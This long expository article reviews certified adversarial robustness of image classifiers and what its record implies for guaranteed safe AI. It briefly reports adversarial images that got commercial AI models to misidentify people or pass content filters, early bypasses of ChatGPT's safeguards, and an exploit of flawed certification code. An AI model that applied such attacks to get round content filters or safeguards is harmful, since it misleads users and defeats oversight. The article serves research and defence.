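# What the scaling record of certified robustness implies for provable AI safety

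## Robustness certificates and guaranteed safe AI

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that no small change to a particular input will alter a trained neural network's answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Guaranteed safe AI is a newer and much more ambitious family of proposals, under which developers would attach a quantitative guarantee of safe behaviour to an AI system. Researchers in both areas distrust testing. Certified robustness has about a decade of measurements on networks of growing size, so it is a natural place to look for evidence of how much can be proved about AI systems.

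### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. They found such a change, barely visible to a person, for every image they tried on every network they studied.

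Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy on the altered digits to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier got 51% of them right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds. A tester who tries only random noise will therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

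Current commercial models still have the weakness found in the small networks of 2013. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a standard, years-old attack to compute perturbations on publicly available image models, then sent the altered images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time when the aim was to make a system misidentify a person or let through an image it should have filtered.

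Testing with deliberate attacks is better than testing with noise, but it has a poor history too. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all of which claimed robustness without a proof. Seven worked by making the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so existing attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. In one new attack, the researchers ran the network as usual but replaced the component that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues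 (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen more published defences, whose inventors had already tried attacks adapted to their own methods.

Athalye and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one attack that works, but a defender has to show that none does. The defender cannot feasibly do this by checking every altered image. A 32×32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may change by up to two levels in either direction on the usual 0–255 scale, the number of possible images is up to 5^3,072, which has more than two thousand digits.

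### What a certificate proves

Certification replaces the search with a proof. The proof requires a definition of "small change", and the field measures change with an ℓp norm. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed radius ε of a given input. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the norm ball around x. A certificate is a proof that F is locally robust at x.

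*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a related quantity, the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from x to the nearest point where the answer changes. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on this radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

The radii in use are small. Researchers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A 224×224 colour image, the usual format for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs used as the field's hard benchmark), has 150,528 colour values. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels if the rest stay fixed, or all of them to change by about 0.09 of a level each. Radii under different norms can't be compared directly. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is a smaller number, but it allows every value to change by two levels at once, and the corners of that ball are at an ℓ2 distance of about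 3 from the original image, more than twenty times 36/255.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) set the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, so that the ℓ2 ball would have roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The conversion is ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of dimensions. It yields 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels, but about 63/255 if d is 3,072, the number of colour values. The radius is a convention and isn't based on human eyesight or the abilities of attackers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, still use it to compare results across several image datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, also report ImageNet results at a larger ℓ2 radius of 1, which is enough to move every colour value by about two-thirds of a level on the 0–255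 scale.

A certifier, or verifier, is the program that looks for the proof. It is sound if the network really is robust whenever the program reports that it is. It is complete if it always either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. A certifier that is sound but incomplete may return "unknown" for an input where the network is robust. Complete certifiers have trouble with modern networks because they require so much computation, so the field mostly relies on incomplete ones, and a missing certificate is then no evidence of fragility. Deterministic certificates, which come from bounding the network's computation, hold with certainty. Randomized smoothing, a method that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives certificates that hold with high probability, usually at least 99.9%.

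Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks anyone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which the certifier finds a certificate at the stated radius.

Suppose that a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, that attacks flip its answer on 25 of those, and that a certifier proves robustness for 50. Clean accuracy is 90%, attacked accuracy 65% and certified accuracy 50%. The share of images on which the network is both right and robust lies between 50% and 65%. For each of the 15 correctly classified images that were neither flipped nor certified, either the network is fragile and the attacks missed it, or it is robust and the certifier cannot prove it. For this network, better attacks can only lower the upper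 bound, and better certifiers can only raise the lower bound.

### One certificate worked through

The easiest certificate to understand uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If its Lipschitz bound is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the vector of scores by at most L × r.

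If a network with L = 1 scores "cat" 0.5 above the runner-up, "dog", its answer changes only if the "dog" score reaches the "cat" score. The smallest change that does this lowers "cat" by 0.25 and raises "dog" by 0.25, which moves the list of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. Since the scores never move further than the input does, the input has to move at least 0.35 as well. The network therefore labels every image closer than that a cat. Classes that score below "dog" would need a larger change to reach "cat", so only the runner-up matters.

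In general, the difference between two scores changes at most √2 times as fast as the list of scores does. The certified radius is therefore the lead of the top class divided by √2 × L. This is the ℓ2 case of the central theorem in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). A radius of 0.35 is about 90/255, or 90 levels, which is well above 36/255. A lead of 0.2 would have been enough to certify 36/255.

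The calculation takes only one run of the network, but the certified radius shrinks as L grows. With a Lipschitz bound of 100, the same lead of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.0035, less than one level of one colour value. Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a valid L for most standard designs, but Brau and colleagues note that the product is typically far too large. Researchers who want useful certificates of this kind therefore build the bound into the network from the start.

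The argument does not depend on what the picture actually shows. If the picture shows a dog and the network labels it as something else, the certificate proves that the network stays wrong throughout the ball. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network also classifies correctly.

### Guarantees about points, reported as an average

A certified accuracy of 60% means that the classifier is correct and provably robust on 60% of the test images. Each guarantee covers only one image and its norm ball, so the figure is not a guarantee about the classifier as a whole. No useful classifier could be locally robust at every possible input, because a classifier that assigns two different classes has a boundary between them, and inputs right beside that boundary are within ε of a different answer.

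The average certified accuracy on a test set supports a claim about inputs that nobody has certified, under conditions that Mangal and colleagues spell out. Suppose that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, that images of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, and that no change within ε alters an image's true class. Then no attacker confined to radius ε can push expected accuracy below the certified accuracy for that distribution. By a standard inequality, an estimate from 10,000 test images is within about 1.4 percentage points of that certified accuracy, with 95% confidence. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because pictures from a new camera or a new country may not resemble the test set.

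A developer can run the certifier on each new input and have the system decline to answer when the certifier returns no certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the attacker stayed within the certified radius, any answer that passes this check is the one the network would have given to the unaltered input. The check does not show that the answer is correct.

Averages also hide the worst cases. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show how vulnerable the most easily attacked inputs are. They gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, choosing images likely to lie near a class boundary, and trained a network on attacked images, a standard defence that does not prove robustness. Then they looked for small perturbations that would bring back the original label. These worked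 on 91% of the planted images whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 37% of normal test images. Because the planted images were chosen for their weakness, the 91% figure does not estimate the risk in use, but it does show that a subgroup can be much more vulnerable than the average suggests. A certificate is more specific than an average because it concerns one named input, and a single counterexample refutes it.

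### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the case against testing to AI systems in general. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour before release, can find failures but cannot show that none remain. The paper's example is ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of evaluation.

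"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Where neither is possible, the definition also allows an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. It also calls for a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, and a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

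One proposed example of guaranteed safe AI is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those that serve human health. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. Verification means showing that, according to the world model, the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays below a fixed, conservative bound.

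A robustness certificate has counterparts to two of these components. Its specification is "the same answer everywhere in this norm ball", and its verifier is the certifier. The certificate needs no world model, because the property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a serious restriction, because without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while safety usually depends on outcomes. For example, whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on biology, so it can't be determined by inspecting the screening network alone.

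Certified accuracy is high on small image datasets and has risen slowly on harder ones. Few authors argue in full what this record implies for guaranteed safe AI, but it can be read in three ways. It can be read as a proof of concept, because researchers have proved worthwhile properties of large neural networks and can prove more when they design the networks to make proof easier. It can also be read as a warning, because proving even one narrow property of a classifier has taken so much effort that the prospects for proving anything as broad as safety look poor. Or it may be largely irrelevant, because guaranteed safe AI would prove other things by other means, for instance by checking a system's outputs without examining the network that produced them.

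## Certified accuracy from small images to ImageNet

All three readings use the same measurements. A certified accuracy means little without its dataset, norm, radius and type of certificate, and much of the disagreement about how fast the field has moved comes from comparing results that differ in these respects.

Besides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers mostly use two datasets of intermediate difficulty. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of images the same size as CIFAR-10's, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs. For deterministic certificates in the ℓ2 norm, Hu and colleagues collected the earlier results when they presented their network LipNeXt in January 2026. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for randomized smoothing. Recent ℓ∞ figures appear in Ladner, Kaulen and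 colleagues' (2026) report on an annual contest between verification programs, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The table gives an earlier and a recent certified accuracy for each setting. "Generated images" are extra training pictures from an image-generating model.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Certificate | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
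| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.25 | smoothing | 50.6% (2019) | 92.0% (2025) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | deterministic | 62.6% (2021) | 73.2% (2026); 81.7% with generated images |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1 | smoothing | 22.0% (2019) | 46.6% (2025) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | deterministic | – | 66.0% (2026) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | deterministic | about 40% (2022) | 35.5% (2026) |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | deterministic | 34.8% (2021) | 44.1% (2026); 55.2% with generated images |
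| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | deterministic | 24.7% (2023) | 35.0% (2026) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | deterministic | – | 28.4% (2026) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | deterministic | 35.0% (2023) | 41.2% (2026) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | deterministic | 14.2% (2023) | 22.4% (2026) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | smoothing | 49% (2019) | 74% (2025) |

In the row for ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the newer figure is lower than the older one because it comes from a network of ordinary design, while the older one comes from a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound.

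### How LipNeXt works

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds usually gives far too large a bound for the whole network, but it works well when each layer preserves distances. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances because they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Many earlier designs trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one each time the network ran, which took a lot of computation.

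Hu and colleagues keep each matrix orthogonal throughout training. At every update they multiply it by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that transposing A reverses its sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but each update is small enough that the first few terms of its series, I + A + A²/2, usually suffice. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so after each full pass through the training data, Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest one that is exactly orthogonal.

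An image classifier also must combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture. Most networks do this with convolutions, small grids of weights that slide across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the picture, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block moves a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without these shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

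The resulting network has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so a certificate at radius 1 requires the top class to lead by about 1.41, compared with 0.2 at radius 36/255.

### The deterministic record on ImageNet

Critics of Lipschitz-based certification have found it weakest on ImageNet. The certified accuracies below are all deterministic and use the ℓ2 norm. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius.

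| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ (2024) | 83 million | yes | 49.0%, 38.3% | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

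At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose by 6.2 points in three years while networks grew about fortyfold. LipNeXt leads the best BRONet by only half a point, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. By the inequality mentioned earlier, ImageNet's 50,000 test images determine certified accuracy only to within about 0.6 points, so this lead is weak evidence that the larger network is better at this radius. The comparison is slightly unfair to LipNeXt, though, because generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy and LipNeXt had none on ImageNet.

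The improvement at radius 1 is larger, at 8.2 points, and most of it seems to come from better classification. LiResNet classified less than 20% of images correctly when trained for this radius, compared with 41% for LipNeXt. The share of correct answers that carry a certificate fell from about 76% to 55%.

LipNeXt also trains much faster than its size suggests. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter version and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. This is partly because LipNeXt's operations work well in low-precision arithmetic, while BRONet's use complex numbers, for which the usual software has no low-precision format.

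Low precision can undermine a Lipschitz certificate, which is a theorem about real numbers, because computers round those numbers. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's bound therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification. They also describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an older Lipschitz-based method. Tobler and colleagues obtained a model with a reported certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at ℓ2 radius 1.58, then found adversarial examples within the supposedly certified radius. Nobody has shown a comparable failure in LipNeXt, but a deterministic proof doesn't guarantee that the program implements it correctly.

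### What more parameters buy

Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's gains as "non-saturating", meaning they do not level off as the network grows. Their main evidence is a set of networks trained on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified at radius 1. They kept the depth at 32 layers and increased the width (the number of channels in each layer). Each layer's matrix is square, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the width.

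| Width | Parameters (approximate) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the parameters by 16, or four doublings. Certified accuracy rises by 7.1 points, or about 1.8 points per doubling, and the individual steps are all between 1.6 and 2.0. Clean accuracy rises faster, at 2.8 points per doubling, so the gap widens as the networks grow.

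Extending this line gives an unreliable estimate for several reasons, the first being that the line is based on five networks of one design on one dataset. At 1.8 points per doubling, reaching 50% certified accuracy on the 400 classes would take about eleven more doublings, or a network of roughly 2.5 trillion parameters. That would be enormous but not absurd by the standards of language models.

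The next doubling, from 1 to 2 billion parameters, has been tried on the full ImageNet, where it added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. The gain at radius 1 is less of a slowdown than it looks, because all the accuracies are lower with 1,000 classes. It is about 6% of the starting value, the same as for the last doubling in the table. At 36/255, the gain is only about 2%.

Adding depth works less well than adding width. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then leveled off at 26.8% with 128. This plateau is uncertain because, in a separate comparison of billion-parameter networks, Hu and colleagues list what appears to be the same 128-layer configuration at 28.9%, which is 2.1 points higher. That difference is larger than the gain from any single doubling of width. If retraining the same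 network can change the result that much, establishing a trend of 1.8 points per doubling requires more than one run at each size.

Larger networks also need more data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without generated images, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by two points. At 108/255, however, certified accuracy fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images fixed the problem and raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, a larger gain than the extra parameters had produced. Doubling the network's size then added another 2.5 points. Brau and colleagues cite a similar finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training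 set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

Adding parameters achieves little without a good design. On Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, SLL X-Large, a 2023 network with 1.1 billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 23.2%. Sandwich, from the same year, reached 24.7% with 39 million parameters, and the smaller version of LipNeXt reached 32.0% with 64 million. So the slope in the table describes one architecture and may be different for the next.

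### The faster record of randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives very different certified accuracy on ImageNet. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. If p is above one half, no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius, can alter the majority vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier uses a cautious lower limit estimated from a sample. If σ is 0.5 and the lower limit on p is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

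This argument does not depend on the network's size or structure, so it applies even to networks that were not designed for certification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They trained their classifier on noisy images because ordinary classifiers handle noise poorly. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier.

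The denoiser makes mistakes, and the cleaned image can differ enough from a real photograph to confuse the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that caused the most damaging mistakes and trained the classifier further on the resulting images. On ImageNet they report certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1, 56% at 1.5, 40% at 2, 38% at 2.5 and 29% at 3. In their tests with the same classifier, the method of Carlini and colleagues reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3, even after the classifier had some training on denoised images.

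These smoothing results are far above the deterministic ones. At radius 1, smoothing certifies 64% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Smoothing also certifies more images at radius 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 36/255, a radius less than a third as large.

The smoothing figures come from small samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 100 ImageNet images. With a sample that small, a result of 74% is compatible with a true value between about 65% and 82%, so it can't be distinguished from the 2022 figure of 71%. Larger samples are common but still modest. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations stop at 1,000 images.

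The reason is the amount of computation required. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method needs up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which takes over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 test images, or nearly two minutes per image. Most later work uses 10,000 copies, but the diffusion approach has to run a large denoiser on each one. The computation required is falling. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

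Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9993, and the certified radius can't exceed 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise this ceiling only to 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments of Hedayatnia and colleagues, clean accuracy was 79% at the noise level they used for radii up to 1.5, and 68% at twice that level, which they needed for larger radii.

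Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a run over the 50,000 ImageNet test images could produce as many as 50 false certificates. Hu and colleagues think this rules the method out for security-critical uses. Their standard is stricter than the definition of guaranteed safe AI, which accepts a bound on the probability of failure. For a comparison with guaranteed safe AI, smoothing results therefore belong in the record alongside the deterministic ones, as long as the two are kept on separate trend lines.

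### ℓ∞ certificates

In the ℓ∞ norm, the usual radii shrink as the images become harder. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the standard radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. A radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 76 brightness levels, while 1/255 allows a change of only one. Comparing certified accuracy across these datasets therefore understates how much harder the larger images are.

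The recent figures in the opening table come from ordinary seven-layer convolutional networks. Their developer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained them to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, on all 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.0% at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 83.5%. At 8/255 it was 35.5%, with a clean accuracy of 57.2%.

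Some of these figures might rise with more computing time. A wider version of the 2/255 network has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the program ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images. If the network is robust on all of those, it is right and robust on almost 75% of the test set, more than the narrower network can reach. Across all six networks in the experiment, including two for Tiny-ImageNet, the program failed to reach an answer in about 5% of its attempts.

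At 8/255, networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this setting. One of them, SortNet, reached about 40% certified accuracy in 2022. Brau and colleagues note that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at this radius is 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. Someone who wants a proof at this radius currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier than someone who is satisfied with surviving every known attack. Because the two figures come from different networks, the gap of about 34 points does not measure how much robustness the certifiers fail to prove.

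Smoothing can also supply ℓ∞ certificates, because an ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball whose radius is √d times larger, where d is the number of colour values in the image. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55, so ℓ∞ radius 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. A smoothing method from 2019 has a certified accuracy of 63.4% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, which implies at least 63.4% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, close to the best deterministic result above. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes certificates converted in this way as state of the art for ℓ∞. However, the required ℓ2 radius grows with both the ℓ∞ radius and the image size. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best smoothing result has already dropped to 46.6% at radius 1. For a 224×224 photograph, even ℓ∞ radius 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of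 about 1.5.

### Verifying networks as they are

LipNeXt can be large because its design makes the proof trivial. Verification is harder for general-purpose programs such as α,β-CROWN, which must handle networks of many designs and whatever property the user specifies. VNN-COMP tests these programs every year on a shared set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program scores by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample.

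The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters that has been a benchmark since 2022. It accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. The other image classifiers were much smaller, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and 3.6 million for Tiny-ImageNet. Some networks for other tasks were tiny. For example, the controller for a simulated drone had 275 parameters.

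Two of the competition's networks were vision transformers, which use the architecture behind current language models. They had about 70,000 parameters each, and the α,β-CROWN team had cut down their layers to make verification feasible. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, but they are referring to methods that bound the network's computation. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, and the ImageNet classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified with it is a transformer.

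In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. This success rate is not a certified accuracy, and it is weak evidence of progress on images because many of the problems concern small control networks and the people who propose image problems often remove those that a simple method can already solve. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, so writing a competitive verifier has become much easier, though the verification problem itself is no easier.

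### Where progress has been slow

Certified accuracy on ImageNet is low, but it has risen about as fast as on CIFAR-10. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, without generated images, deterministic certified accuracy has risen by about two points a year on both CIFAR-10 (since 2021) and ImageNet (since 2023). On Tiny-ImageNet it has risen by over three points a year. The ImageNet results started later and from a lower level, and clean accuracy under these methods is also far lower on ImageNet, at 57% against 85% on CIFAR-10.

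Progress at larger radii has been much slower. On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, a network called AOL reached 49.0% in 2022, and LipNeXt does not match it without generated images. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, LipNeXt's 22.2% equals SLL X-Large's result from 2023. With generated images, LipNeXt beats the best earlier network at this radius by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100. This is partly because developers choose which radius to favour. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) describe the Lipschitz bound as a setting that trades accuracy against robustness, and AOL is at the robust end, with a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. Still, most recent gains have been in clean accuracy and at the smallest radius.

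The deterministic ℓ∞ record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 seems to have changed the least, since the 40% certified accuracy from 2022 is still higher than that of the best ordinary networks of 2026.

Smoothing's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose by 22 points between 2019 and 2022, largely because Carlini and colleagues could reuse models that others had trained for different purposes. It is hard to tell how much accuracy has improved since then because it is measured on small samples.

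On ImageNet, networks with deterministic certificates grew from 51 million parameters to 2 billion in three years, but only in architectures that researchers built around the proof. The largest network in the main competition for general-purpose verifiers is the same one as in 2022.

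## Why certified accuracy rises slowly

A correctly classified image can lack a certificate because the network is fragile near that image, or because the network is robust but the certifier cannot prove it. The learning gap is the accuracy lost to fragility, and the proof gap is the accuracy lost to failed proofs. The gaps have different causes, only some of which would hinder other proofs about AI systems.

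### Both gaps in one network

Measuring the gaps requires clean, attacked and certified accuracy for the same network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports all three for a seven-layer "student" network, which learned from a "teacher" of the same design that had trained on attacked images. Training pushed the student to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, and to keep its interval bounds tight. Interval bounds are simple limits on how far each neuron's value can move, and tighter bounds make the network easier to verify.

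The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. The learning gap is clean minus attacked accuracy, and the proof gap is attacked minus certified accuracy. The row for intervals alone comes from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of training methods that used a different attack and verifier.

| Network | Radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Learning gap | Proof gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
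| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 16.3 | about 72 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Intervals alone | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% | 31.6 | about 42 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 17.0 | 0.9 |

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the student's true learning gap at 2/255 is between 10.8 and 14.1 points, and its true proof gap is between 0 and 3.3 points. The learning gap therefore makes up at least three-quarters of the student's drop from clean to certified accuracy at 2/255, and at least 95% at 8/255.

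The teacher's results show that proof is a bigger problem than these figures suggest. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and certified the teacher on none of the first ten. Ten images are a small sample, compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, but even that is far below the student's 65%.

The student's proof gap is small because training changed the network to suit the verifier. This lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points and attacked accuracy by 4.0 points at 2/255, and by 19.9 and 5.3 points at 8/255. Imperfect copying of the teacher doesn't explain the loss, because the student did about as well as the teacher at 2/255 when the researchers removed the interval bounds from training, reaching 88.6% clean and 73.6% attacked accuracy. The network trained on intervals alone has almost no proof gap but the lowest accuracy of the three. Much of the difficulty of proof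 therefore appears as lower clean and attacked accuracy, which the proof gap doesn't measure.

### Comparison with the best adversarially trained network

The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues first trained a very deep network on 500 million samples, mostly generated images, and reached 73.7% under attack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues then added a step to this network before each activation function. The step replaces values near their average with the average itself, so that small changes there have no effect.

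The added step has a gradient of zero near the average, which could mislead attacks that follow the gradient, as happened with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. One of the four attacks in the standard test uses no gradients, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, so the earlier figure of 73.7% is safer to rely on.

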